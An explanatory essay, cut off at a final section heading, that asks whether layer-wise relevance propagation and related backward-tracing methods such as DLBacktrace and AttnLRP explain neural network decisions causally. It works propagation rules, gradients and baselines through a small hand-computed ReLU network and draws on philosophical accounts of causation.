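# Does tracing relevance backward through a neural network explain its decisions causally?

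## What it means to call an explanation of a network causal

A neural network is a long arithmetic calculation that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a prompt, into an output, such as a label or a next word. Training fixes the weights, the numbers that the calculation multiplies by, and after that anyone with the model's files can follow every step. *RelP* (2025) represents a language model as a directed graph in which each node is a component of the model and each edge is a direct computational dependency. The forward pass runs this graph from input to output. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) writes the forward pass as a recursion. The activations of layer 0 are the input, a(0) = x; each later layer applies its own function to the activations of the layer before it, a(l) = f(l)(a(l−1)); and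 the activations of the last layer are the output. Software such as PyTorch also keeps the graph with its edges reversed, because training has to send gradients back through it. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) uses the reversed graph to send back explanatory scores instead.

Even a modest network multiplies millions of numbers, so following every step does not tell a person why it gave one answer and not another. Attribution reduces the calculation to a score for each input or component that measures how much it contributed to one output. Backward relevance tracing starts from the output and redistributes it layer by layer until it reaches the input. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) is the standard example. Perturbation methods change or remove inputs and record how the output changes. Surrogate methods fit a simpler model that imitates the network, and people then interpret the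 simpler model instead. Defenders of backward tracing hold that it derives the explanation from the network's own computation, and that the other two families only approximate the decision.

The following network is small enough to check that claim by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, two hidden units and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
y = h1 − h2

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. When x1 = x2 = 1, the forward pass gives h1 = 2, h2 = 1 and y = 1. When only one input is 1, h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, so y is still 1. When both inputs are 0, y is 0. For inputs of 0 and 1, the network therefore computes "x1 or x2", and h2 subtracts the surplus when both inputs are 1.

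### Who makes the claim, and who denies it

Sankarapu, Chitroda and colleagues (2025) write in *DLBacktrace* that relevance "is calculated directly from the network itself", so the user doesn't need a second algorithm with its own settings and assumptions. They work at the vendor AryaXAI, and their method is a product that developers can install as Lexsi Labs' *DLBacktrace*. They contrast it with two rivals that "give approximate values". Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients between a baseline input and the real one, needs somebody to construct the baseline. Shapley values, which divide the output among the features, depend in practice on a sample from the dataset. DLBacktrace needs neither a baseline nor a sample, and it gives the same scores every time.

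These points only concern what the calculation doesn't need. None of them shows that a score equals the difference an input made. Sankarapu and colleagues still say that the scores "quantify the dependence of the final prediction on each input source", and they suggest that engineers could shut down whole nodes or pathways based on their total contribution. This is a much stronger claim, because if an engineer removes a pathway for its low score, the score needs to predict the effect of removing it.

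Researchers with no product to sell describe LRP in similar language. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) says LRP explains why a model made a decision, while plain gradients only show which regions have large gradients. *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026) argues from conservation, the property that relevance adds up to the same total in every layer, that the trace takes the total evidence into account throughout the computation graph. But both papers, like *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), treat LRP as a method with propagation rules. The geoscience paper calls the choice of rule for each layer a design choice that needs justifying, and it classes LRP as an "implicit-baseline" method. So an analyst who uses LRP still makes the kind of choices that Sankarapu and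 colleagues criticize in other methods, though these choices are less visible.

Two of the people behind DLBacktrace are more careful in *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025). A table in that paper labels post-hoc methods, which are applied to a model after training, "correlational, approximate" and mechanistic methods "causal, structurally grounded". Its post-hoc examples are LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM, and its mechanistic examples are circuits, activation patching and tracing. The surrounding text pairs activation patching with causal tracing, in which researchers change activations inside the model, which suggests that "tracing" in the table does not mean relevance tracing. The paper discusses DL-Backtrace with the post-hoc methods and praises it as deterministic and free of baselines. It then says of all the methods it has just described that the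 challenge remains to tell an account grounded in the model's actual computation from a plausible story.

The table is open to dispute, because SHAP changes inputs and reruns the model, which is more than recording correlations. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, by Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, goes further and bases a black-box method on the formal theory of actual causality, so an explanation can be called causal even when the method never looks inside the network.

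The opposite camp denies that any method applied after training can guarantee a faithful attribution. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, write from Guide Labs, which trains its own interpretable model, so they have an interest here too. Their argument is that ordinary training rewards prediction and nothing else. It gives a model no reason to respond sensibly to a missing input, and no reason to behave in a straight line between the gradient at one point and the effect of a large change. Post-hoc methods may succeed on a given model, they allow, but nothing guarantees it. They ask three things of a causally faithful attribution:

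- Nativeness: the variables that receive scores are part of the computation that produces the output.
- Agreement: the scores predict the effect of an intervention before anyone performs it. If Δ is the observed change in the output and Δ̂ the change that the scores imply, then |Δ − Δ̂| must not exceed a stated tolerance.
- Validity: training has prepared the model for the altered states that the intervention creates.

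Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) put the objection differently in their survey, *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. They write that post-hoc methods rely on "auxiliary approximations rather than the model's native computation", and that interventions on internal components only partly fix this. That describes surrogate models fairly but fits backward tracing badly, since a trace uses the model's own weights and activations and trains nothing extra. The vendor therefore has a good reply to Gao and colleagues but a weaker one to Madsen and colleagues, because a score computed entirely from the model's own values can still predict the wrong effect.

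### Interventions, effects and paths

The usual formal language for such questions comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A structural causal model is a list of variables, each with an equation that computes it from its direct causes. An intervention, written do(X := x), replaces the equation for X with a chosen value and recomputes everything downstream. A trained network already has this form. Someone studying a network has all the equations, which an epidemiologist would have to infer from data, and can carry out any intervention exactly.

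Pearl ranks causal questions on three rungs, and evidence from a lower rung is not enough to establish a claim on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the rungs with a language model that refuses harmful requests. On the rung of association, a researcher asks whether certain activations go together with refusal. If they do, this shows only that refusal can be decoded from that layer. On the rung of intervention, the researcher overwrites the activations and compares refusal rates. A change in the rate shows that intervening there affects refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the researcher has found the refusal mechanism. On the counterfactual rung, the researcher takes a single prompt that the model answered harmfully and asks what change would have made the model refuse.

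An explanation of a single decision is usually a counterfactual claim. Joshi and colleagues consider such claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too strong when the network is deterministic and the variable is a number inside it, because one can replace that number and rerun the network on the same input. Their warning is more convincing when the variable is a concept such as refusal, because nobody knows beforehand which activations represent it.

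In the example network the reruns take a few seconds each. All of them start from x1 = x2 = 1.

| Change | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| x1 := 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x1 := 0 and x2 := 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 := −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 := 0, as seen by h1 only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x1 := 0, as seen by h2 only | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The total effect of an input is the difference between the original output and the output after an intervention on that input, counting every path from the input to the output. Changing x1 to 0 gives a total effect of 1 − 1 = 0, and changing it to −1 gives a total effect of 1. Both results are correct because each compares x1 with a different alternative. This matters for the complaint about baselines, because how much difference x1 made is undefined until somebody specifies what x1 would have been instead.

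*Neural Network Attributions* (2019) defines the causal attribution of an input as an average causal effect, which for a two-valued input is the expected output under do(x = 1) minus the expected output under do(x = 0). Suppose x2 is 1 half the time. Setting x1 to 1 always gives y = 1, and setting it to 0 gives y = x2, so the average effect of x1 is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If x2 is 1 nine times in ten, the average effect falls to 0.1. But for the particular input pair (1, 1), changing x1 to 0 leaves y at 1, so the effect of x1 there is zero however often x2 is 1 in other cases.

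A path-specific effect is the effect of a change that passes along one route while the others keep their original values. If x1 is removed for h1 only, the output drops from 1 to 0, an effect of +1. If it is removed for h2 only, the output rises to 2, an effect of −1. The two cancel, so the total effect is zero even though x1 affects the output through both routes. *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2024) applies questions of this form to image classifiers, for example whether a prediction would have been higher if signals along particular paths had been blocked. In language models the standard tool is activation patching, which replaces one component's activation with its value from another input and reruns the network. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, groups it with path patching and causal tracing as techniques that share the interventional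 logic of mediation analysis, the study of how an effect passes through intermediate variables.

Necessity and sufficiency are yes-or-no properties. A factor is necessary for an output if the output would not have occurred without it, and sufficient if it secures the output with the other factors absent. *Neural Networks Decoded* (2024) treats an explanation as a masked copy of the input, which suits testing for sufficiency by keeping some features, blanking the rest, and checking whether the output stays the same. In the example, x1 and x2 are each sufficient, but neither is necessary. Philosophers call this overdetermination. The textbook case is two assassins who each fire a fatal shot. Anyone who equates causing with making a difference must conclude that neither assassin killed the victim.

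### Production and dependence

Ned Hall argues in *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004) that "cause" names two relations. One is dependence, where e would not have occurred if c had not occurred. The other is production, where c helps to bring about e. If two assassins each do enough to kill the same person, each produces the death, but the death depends on neither. On Hall's account, production is transitive, runs through a continuous chain of intermediates, and is determined by the intrinsic character of the process together with the laws of nature, regardless of any backup causes elsewhere. Dependence need not have any of these features, but it allows omissions, events that fail to happen, to be causes.

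One event can also depend on another without any process connecting them. Suppose a guard stops a burglar from cutting an alarm wire, and the alarm later rings. The ringing depends on the guard, but nothing travelled from the guard to the bell. Hall calls this double prevention, and he argues that the principles that let a counterfactual theory handle overdetermination fail in such cases. He therefore gives up looking for a single relation that covers both dependence and connection by a process.

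Hall illustrates his cases with diagrams of firing "neurons", a name he calls merely picturesque, but the distinction carries over quite directly to real networks. A backward trace starts from the actual activations and follows what fed into what, which is a matter of production. At (1, 1) both inputs feed h1, and a trace will credit both, although the output depends on neither alone. At (1, 0), h2 is 0, so a rule that shares out relevance in proportion to activation times weight gives it none. But the output depends on h2 being 0, because forcing h2 to 1 would lower y to 0. The −1 inside h2 has the role of the guard, since without it h2 would have been 1 and cancelled the output.

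*Making a Contribution and Making a Difference* sets out David Lewis's counterfactual analysis, which can credit x1 at (1, 1) while still relying on dependence. On this analysis, c causes e if a chain of dependence links them, even if e does not depend on c directly. The value of h1 depends on x1, and the value of y depends on h1 when h2 is held at its actual value. That makes x1 a cause of y, much as in a layer-by-layer trace. The problem is that chains of dependence are too easy to find. If a network computed h1 − h1, its output would be zero for every input, but a chain of dependence would still run from x1 to that zero through each copy of h1.

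Philosophers have not settled whether the split is real. De Vreese and Weber (2008), in *Conceptual Analysis of Causation*, an article about confusion and bad arguments in the debate, rank Hall as probably the most influential pluralist of this kind. Some philosophers reject pluralism and hold that all causation is production. Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, surveys the main theories, finds that none gives a complete reductive analysis, and takes from some of them useful narrower notions, such as total, contributing and direct cause. Kistler's approach is the practical one for networks, because a person can insist on knowing which relation a score measures without saying what causation really is.

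### Four readings of "causally grounded"

Calling a trace causally grounded may mean (a) that the method computes it from the network's own operations. Sankarapu and colleagues argue for this reading, which is close to the nativeness condition of Madsen and colleagues. It is also the easiest reading to satisfy. In the example, any rule that treats the two inputs alike and conserves relevance down to them must give each input one half at (1, 1). A rule that ignored the hidden units and divided y by the number of inputs would give the same result. Anyone with the network's equations can calculate any causal quantity, but a given propagation rule may calculate something else.

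On reading (b), the score equals the effect of a stated intervention. This is the agreement condition, and it requires specifying which variable is set, to what value, and what is held fixed. A score of one half equals the average effect of x1 when x2 is 1 half the time, but not when x2 is 1 more or less often. Nor does it equal the effect at (1, 1) of setting x1 to 0, which is 0, or to −1, which is 1. Joshi and colleagues use the word estimand for the quantity that would answer the question if one could compute it exactly. Calling Shapley values approximate implies that they have an estimand, which a limited sample only approaches. A trace cannot be approximate in this sense until its defenders name an estimand for it, and lacking one is not an advantage.

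On reading (c), the trace marks a pathway that is necessary or sufficient for the output. Whether a component is necessary can depend on the layer. Neither input is necessary at (1, 1), but h1 is, since setting it to 0 changes y to −1. With h2 at 0 the output is 2, so h1 is sufficient for an output of "at least 1" but not "exactly 1", and a study has to say which it means. Joshi and colleagues note that if ablating a circuit (removing a small part of the graph that supposedly produces a behaviour) changes the behaviour, this shows that the ablation has an effect, but not that the behaviour is produced only in that circuit. Sufficient explanations may not be unique either, since x1 and x2 are equally good ones in the example.

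Reading (d) concerns the world that the data describe. Let x1 record whether it rained and x2 whether the road is wet, and let the network predict slow traffic. Setting x1 to 0 in the network does not change the prediction. But if it had not rained, the road would usually have been dry too, so both inputs and the prediction would have been 0. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023) accounts for this by splitting an input's total effect into a direct part and an indirect part that runs through the other inputs it influences. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) also draws a causal graph over the features before assigning scores, though it aims to explain single predictions rather than estimate causal effects in a population. Both need a causal graph in addition to the network, because the network's weights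 do not contain one. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* makes a similar point about LRP on models of the Lorenz-63 system, a set of chaotic equations that stands in for weather. The scores are better suited to auditing which variables the model relies on than to diagnosing the system's own instability.

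## How relevance is traced from output to input

An input's relevance score depends on the propagation rule used to compute it. In the example network at x1 = x2 = 1, where h1 = 2, h2 = 1 and y = 1, published rules give each input a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Some of these rules also depend on a setting that the analyst picks.

### Dividing up the output

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP to show which pixels of an image count for or against a classification. The paper assumes that the output f(x) is positive when the classifier detects the object, negative when it doesn't, and zero when uncertainty is maximal. The relevance of the output unit is f(x) itself. Each unit then passes a portion of its relevance, called a message, to every unit that feeds it. The receiving unit's relevance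 is the sum of the messages it gets from above. The messages a unit sends must add up to its relevance. If this holds for every unit, relevance is conserved and the pixel scores add up to f(x).

Bach and colleagues gave a handwritten-digit network a picture of a 2 and traced relevance backward from its output for "6". The lower part of the digit received strongly positive relevance, but the arc at the top, which a 6 lacks, received enough negative relevance to make the whole score for "6" negative.

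When a network has many output classes, the analyst also has to choose which quantity to trace. *RelP* lists the usual options: the raw score of the true class, the predicted class or any other class, or the difference between two of these scores. The trace for "why cat?" therefore starts from a different number than the trace for "why cat and not dog?", and the results can differ.

Conservation does not determine how a unit should divide its relevance. Bach and colleagues show this with a linear classifier that divides f(x) among pixels by the absolute size of their contributions. The scores sum to f(x), but they all have the same sign as the output, so no pixel can count against the decision. They warn that a decomposition that conserves relevance is neither unique nor guaranteed to be meaningful. They define LRP as a set of constraints rather than an algorithm and accept that different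 algorithms can satisfy the constraints with different results, so they do not claim that a network's computation determines a single trace. They suggest an extra constraint for cases where a unit's relevance and total input are both positive. Among the units feeding into it, one that contributed more should not receive less relevance. This constrains only the order of the scores, not their size.

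### The 0-rule, by hand

The most direct rule copies the arithmetic of the forward pass. Unit i, with activation a_i, contributes z_ij = a_i · w_ij to unit j, where w_ij is the weight between them. Unit j adds up these contributions and its bias b_j, a constant fixed in training, to get a total z_j, and then applies an activation function such as ReLU. The 0-rule sends relevance back in the same proportions:

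R(i←j) = (z_ij / z_j) · R_j

R_i = the sum of R(i←j) over all units j that i feeds

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists it as the z-rule. The rule assigns no relevance to the activation function. Bach and colleagues point out that once R_j is known, how unit j divides it doesn't depend on which activation function follows the sum, so the rule also works for functions without a derivative.

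In the example, y receives 2 from h1 and −1 from h2, for a total of 1. So h1 gets a relevance of 2/1 · 1 = 2, and h2 gets −1/1 · 1 = −1.

One layer down, each input contributes 1 to h1, so each gets half of h1's relevance of 2, which is 1. Each input also contributes 1 to h2, and the bias contributes −1, for a total of 1. Since h2 has a relevance of −1, each input gets 1/1 · (−1) = −1 from it, and the bias gets −1/1 · (−1) = +1.

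In total, x1 and x2 each receive a relevance of 1 − 1 = 0, and the bias receives all of the output's relevance. This is odd, but it makes some sense, because small changes to the inputs near (1, 1) don't change y, and y would be zero there without the constant inside h2. But it would be strange to tell a user that a constant produced the answer, because the same constant is present when both inputs are 0, and then y is 0.

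### What the bias keeps

Bach and colleagues show that the inputs of unit j together receive R_j · (1 − b_j/z_j), and that the bias absorbs or injects the rest. For h2, the inputs receive −1 · (1 + 1) = −2, and the bias contributes +1, which brings the total back to h2's relevance of −1. Whether the 0-rule conserves relevance therefore depends on whether one counts the biases.

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) counts biases, as Bach and colleagues did, by treating each one as an extra unit with an activation of 1. It also describes two ways to pass all the relevance down to the inputs. An analyst can spread the bias's share equally over the inputs or leave the bias out of the total. In the example, either method changes what h2 sends to each input from −1 to −0.5, so each input ends up with 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Changing how one bias is handled therefore changes the result of the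 trace from neither input contributing to each contributing half.

Achtibat and colleagues warn against either spreading the bias across the inputs or leaving it out as a general policy. Spreading it can give relevance to a unit whose activation is zero, and one layer further down the rule divides by that zero, which makes the scores explode. Leaving it out can flip the signs of the scores, because the remaining contributions may add up to a number with the opposite sign. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that some rules give nonzero relevance to a feature on which the output does not depend. Spreading the bias is one way this can happen, because it gives a share even to inputs with a weight of zero.

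### Rules that damp noise or favour one sign

When large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, z_j is close to zero and the shares z_ij / z_j become enormous. The ε-rule (epsilon) moves the denominator away from zero by a small constant, with the same sign as z_j:

R(i←j) = z_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) · R_j

The stabiliser absorbs some relevance, and a very large ε absorbs all of it. With a deliberately large ε of 1, the example network assigns 0.08 to each input and 0.25 to the bias, so more than half of the original relevance is lost. *RelP* recommends the ε-rule for sparser, less noisy scores.

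The γ-rule (gamma) amplifies positive contributions. Write z⁺ for a contribution when it is positive and for zero when it isn't. If z_j is positive, then

R(i←j) = (z_ij + γ · z_ij⁺) / (z_j + γ · the sum of all z⁺ into j) · R_j

If z_j is negative, the generalised form of the γ-rule that Achtibat and colleagues use amplifies the negative contributions instead. In networks with many layers, the gradient can vary so erratically that rules close to it produce speckled heatmaps. The γ-rule reduces this noise by damping the contributions whose sign is opposite to that of z_j. Achtibat and colleagues use it in vision transformers but not in language models, where they saw no visible noise. They say analysts must tune γ to the model and the dataset.

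In the example, the γ-rule gives each input ½ · (1 − 1/(1 + 2γ)²) and the bias 1/(1 + 2γ)². With γ = 0, which is the 0-rule, each input gets 0. With γ = 0.25 each gets 0.28, with γ = 1 each gets 0.44, and as γ grows each input's score approaches 0.5. An analyst can therefore get any score from 0 to just under 0.5 for the same decision, and the weights and activations don't determine which γ is right.

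The αβ-rule (alpha-beta) handles the positive and negative contributions separately, each with its own total, so they can no longer cancel in the denominator:

R(i←j) = (α · z_ij⁺ / z_j⁺ − β · z_ij⁻ / z_j⁻) · R_j, with α − β = 1

Here z_ij⁻ is the size of a negative contribution, and z_j⁺ and z_j⁻ are the positive and negative totals including the bias. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) gives two reasons for the rule: it avoids numerical instability, and it lets users weight positive against negative relevance "depending on the user's focus". *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) recommends α = 2 and β = 1 for "nice-looking and sharp heatmaps". These are good reasons for using the rule to produce heatmaps, but none of them concerns whether the relevance scores are correct.

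Sign conventions differ between papers, which can mislead readers. Bach and colleagues wrote the rule with a plus sign and α + β = 1, so their β is the negative of the β in later papers. In one case they set both α and β to ½. Those values would give h2 in the example network a relevance of +0.5, even though h2 lowers the output. This fits badly with their requirement that negative scores mark evidence against the decision.

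*Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks* (2021) states that the later version conserves relevance for any α and β with α − β = 1. This holds only for a unit with contributions of both signs. The unit h1 has no negative contributions, so with α = 2 each input receives 2 · ½ · 2 = 2, and a relevance of 2 becomes a total of 4. The formula has no special case for such units, but software can add one.

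Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z-plus rule, which ignores negative contributions altogether:

R(i←j) = (z_ij⁺ / z_j⁺) · R_j

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) identifies this rule with an earlier method, Excitation Backprop, which treats the trace as a random walk. The walker starts at the output and repeatedly moves to a unit below, choosing each unit with probability proportional to its positive contribution. An input's share of the relevance is the probability that the walk ends there. In the example, the walker always goes from y to h1, and from there to x1 or x2 with equal probability, so each input gets 0.5. The walker never visits h2, so the z-plus trace doesn't show that removing h2 would raise the output from 1 to 2.

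| Rule | h1 | h2 | x1 | x2 | bias of h2 | total at the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-rule | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ε-rule, ε = 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| γ-rule, γ = 1 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 1 |
| αβ-rule, α = 2, β = 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| z-plus rule | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Analysts often use different rules in different layers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that such mixtures give attribution maps empirically more faithful to the model's behaviour than any single rule does. In the example, using the z-plus rule in one layer and the 0-rule in the other gives each input 0.5, regardless of which layer gets which rule. The network treats x1 and x2 alike, so rules that conserve relevance can differ only in how much of it they leave with the bias. Most real networks lack this symmetry, so rules can also differ in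 how they rank the inputs.

### Gradients and baselines

Several other methods work backward from the output. The plain gradient measures how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly. At (1, 1), a small increase in x1 raises h1 and h2 by the same amount, so y stays the same and the gradient is 0. Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by its input's value, which gives 0 for both inputs here. In a ReLU network, this method is equivalent to the 0-rule, except that its scores leave out the relevance assigned to the biases.

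The gradient describes the network's behavior only near the actual input. If the output has levelled off, an input feature may have a gradient of zero even though it was essential to producing that output. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients address this problem by comparing the actual input with a baseline.

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues proposed in 2017, also runs the network on the baseline and propagates the differences between the two runs. In its simplest form, it gives each unit a multiplier, which is the change in the unit's activation divided by the change in its total. With the baseline (0, 0), the total and activation of h1 both go from 0 to 2, so its multiplier is 1. The total of h2 goes from −1 to 1, but its activation only goes from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is ½. Each input changed by 1, and its score is 1 · 1 − 1 · ½ = 0.5. The bias gets nothing because it is the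 same in both runs and cancels out.

Integrated Gradients adds up the gradient along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

score of input i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt, for t from 0 to 1

On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both inputs equal t. The gradient for each input is 1 until h2 turns on at t = ½, and 0 after that. The integral is ½, so each input again scores 0.5. Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at points along the line. For a network with a single hidden layer and a linear output, like this one, the exact integral always equals the DeepLIFT score, but in deeper networks the two methods can differ.

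Both sets of scores add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline, so their total depends on the choice of baseline. With the baseline (0, 1), where y is 1, both methods give both inputs 0. Although the network treats the inputs identically, with the baseline (−1, 0) both methods give x1 two thirds and x2 one third, because x1 is further from its baseline value.

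Bach and colleagues describe a pixel's relevance in LRP as its contribution relative to the state of maximal uncertainty, where f(x) = 0. LRP therefore compares the output with a reference value, but it doesn't specify an input that would produce that value. Although Bach and colleagues count it as an advantage that LRP needs no second input, nobody can check the comparison by running the network on one.

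### DLBacktrace

Sankarapu and colleagues describe DLBacktrace as a procedure on a graph whose root is the output and whose leaves are the inputs. The user sets the relevance at the root, typically to 1, so it may differ from the output score. The user also chooses a mode, a task type and, for some tasks, a confidence threshold.

Default mode is close to the 0-rule. For each unit it computes the sum X_p of the positive contributions, the sum X_n of the negative ones, and the total T = X_p + X_n + b. It then splits the unit's relevance r into three parts:

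R_p = (X_p / T) · r, R_n = (X_n / T) · r, R_b = (b / T) · r

Positive contributors share R_p in proportion to their contributions, negative contributors share R_n in the same way, and the bias keeps R_b. However, an input that pushed the unit up gets nothing if the activation function is flat at its lower end, and an input that pushed it down gets nothing if the function is flat at its upper end. These exceptions depart slightly from the rules of Bach and colleagues, which do not use the activation function once the unit's relevance is known. The printed formula has no stabiliser, so a T near zero causes the same problem as in the 0-rule.

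The February 2025 version also contains a minus sign that can make a unit appear to support the output when it lowered it. A negative contributor with contribution z gets the score (−z / X_n) · R_n, where X_n is a sum of negative numbers. For h2, z = −1, X_n = −1 and R_n = −1, so the score is (1 / −1) · (−1) = +1. Since h1 has a relevance of 2, the hidden layer's total relevance is then 3 instead of 1. Tracing back to the inputs gives each input 2 and the bias −1. This is most likely a slip of notation, because taking the absolute value of X_n in that one expression restores the −1 and gives the same trace as the 0-rule. The formula doesn't show which version the installed software computes, so a user should test it on a small network like this one before relying on the signs.

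Contrastive mode gives every unit two scores, a positive and a negative relevance. At each unit, the algorithm passes the larger score to the contributions that have the same sign as the unit's total, T, and the smaller score to those with the opposite sign. For example, if T is negative and the positive relevance is larger, the inputs that contributed negatively receive the positive relevance. Sankarapu and colleagues recommend this mode for finding features with a harmful influence and detecting bias.

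If the trace of the example network starts with a positive relevance of 1 and a negative relevance of 0, h1 receives the 1 and passes half to each input, while h2 receives 0. The result is the z-plus trace, which doesn't show that h2 opposed the output. The analyst has to start with some negative relevance at the output for h2 to get a nonzero score, and the size of that score depends on the amount chosen.

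### Transformers

Bach and colleagues designed their method for networks whose units add up weighted contributions. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, also multiplies activations by one another and rescales them. It represents each token, a word or part of a word, as a list of numbers. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value for each token. It compares each token's query with all the keys to get raw scores, which the softmax function turns into positive weights that add up to 1. The head's output for that token is the weighted sum of the values.

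Suppose an attention head looks at two tokens, A with a value of 10 and B with a value of 0, and gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Its output is 9. The tokens affect this output both by providing the values and by determining the weights. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) proves that gradient times input fails to conserve relevance when the values and weights are correlated, which they generally are because both come from the same tokens. As a result, some heads get too much relevance and others too little.

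Ali and colleagues therefore hold the attention weights constant during the backward pass. The head becomes a linear layer with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the 0-rule gives all 9 units of relevance to A's value. In software this takes one command per head, which stops gradients from passing through the weights. The query and keys then get no relevance through this head. Yet the output depended heavily on the query, since a different query that reversed the weights would have made the output 1. The trace shows which content the head passed on, but it takes the attention weights as given.

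In many current language models, a token's position enters the calculation only when queries and keys are compared, so a trace that treats attention weights as fixed cannot show that word order mattered. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) calls positional attribution the missing ingredient in explaining transformers.

Normalisation layers cause a worse failure. LayerNorm subtracts the mean from a list of activations and divides by their spread, √(Var + ε), where ε is a tiny constant unrelated to the ε-rule. Doubling all the activations therefore hardly changes the output. Gradient times input in effect measures how the output changes when all the activations scale up together, so it is almost zero here. Ali and colleagues show that only the fraction 1 − Var/(Var + ε) of the relevance passes through the layer. With a variance of 1 and an ε of one millionth, that is about one part in a million. They again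 fix this by treating a factor as constant, here 1/√(Var + ε), which leaves a linear operation that conserves relevance.

The trace then leaves out the effect that activations have on each other's scale. RMSNorm, a simpler relative of LayerNorm, divides each activation by the root of their mean square. It turns the pair (3, 1) into (1.34, 0.45). If the 3 were 0, the second number would be 1.41, so the first activation reduces the second by about two thirds. With the divisor fixed, the trace doesn't show this reduction. Achtibat and colleagues keep the same rule and derive it from a Taylor expansion around zero (a straight-line approximation of a function at a chosen point), so their justification holds only relative to that reference point.

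Activation functions such as GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, are handled with the identity rule, which passes a unit's relevance through unchanged. GELU multiplies its input by a factor that depends on the same input, and the rule treats this factor as constant. The trace therefore doesn't show how close a unit was to switching off, or what kept a unit switched off, as with h2 at (1, 0). According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations left out more, because they applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and did not redistribute relevance through the multilayer perceptron blocks, the other main component of a transformer.

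Attention multiplies values by attention weights, and gates multiply one signal by another that controls how much of it gets through. Applying the ε-rule to each factor separately would give the full relevance to both, doubling the total. The half-rule gives each factor half. Achtibat and colleagues derive this split from Shapley values with a baseline of zero. Removing either factor makes the product zero, so both get equal credit. The split is equal whatever the factors' values, so a gate that stands at 0.99 for every input in the dataset gets as much relevance as the signal it lets through, although it has nothing to do with why one input's result differs from another's. If the baseline were the average input, the gate would get almost no relevance.

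The attention algorithm that Sankarapu and colleagues print for DLBacktrace has no such safeguard. It multiplies the head's relevance by the value and the raw score, then assigns the product to both branches without dividing by anything. The formulas omit the softmax. If single numbers replace the matrices, with a relevance of 1, a value of 3 and a raw score of 2, each branch receives 6. In a note, they attribute any loss of relevance to the network's biases, but here relevance grows from 1 to 12 without any bias.

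Achtibat and colleagues object to holding the attention weights constant, because that rules out any attribution to queries and keys, and they propagate relevance through the softmax instead. Earlier attempts to do so had used the identity rule or spread the leftover relevance equally over the inputs. On a question about an article on Mount Everest, both approaches produced scores as large as 10¹⁵, because they gave relevance to raw scores at or near zero and the next step divided by them. Achtibat and colleagues argue that the softmax needs something like a bias, since it gives every token an equal positive weight even when all the raw scores are zero. Their rule lets that bias absorb part of the relevance:

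R(raw score i) = x_i · (R_i − s_i · the sum of all R_j)

Here x_i is the raw score, s_i the resulting weight, and R_i the relevance that the weight received. In the two-token head, raw scores of 2.2 for A and 0 for B produce weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The half-rule splits the 9 units of relevance equally between A's value and its weight, giving each 4.5. The softmax rule then gives A's raw score 2.2 · (4.5 − 0.9 · 4.5), or about 1, and the other 3.5 go to the bias. The raw score is the product of the query and A's key, so each gets about 0.5. The trace now includes the query, but gives it a small share of the relevance even though changing the query could have changed the output from 9 to 1.

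The query's share of the relevance shrinks further as the head concentrates its weight on one token. In this example, A's raw score keeps 22% of the relevance that reached A's weight. If that weight were 0.999, which takes a raw score of 6.9, the raw score would keep less than 1%. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that a saturated softmax stops the flow of relevance, but reply that the value still receives its half inside attention. That half keeps the total relevance from collapsing, but it doesn't restore the query's share.

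The relevance assigned by the softmax rule can also change when the same constant is added to every raw score, even though this doesn't affect the output. Adding 1 to both raw scores leaves the weights at 0.9 and 0.1, but it changes the relevance of A's raw score from 1 to 1.4 and that of B's from 0 to −0.45. Two heads that attend to the same tokens with the same weights can therefore have different traces. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* makes the general point that LRP gives equivalent networks the same scores only under standard rules on particular architectures, and that special-purpose rules can give them different scores.

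## How perturbation and surrogate methods score inputs

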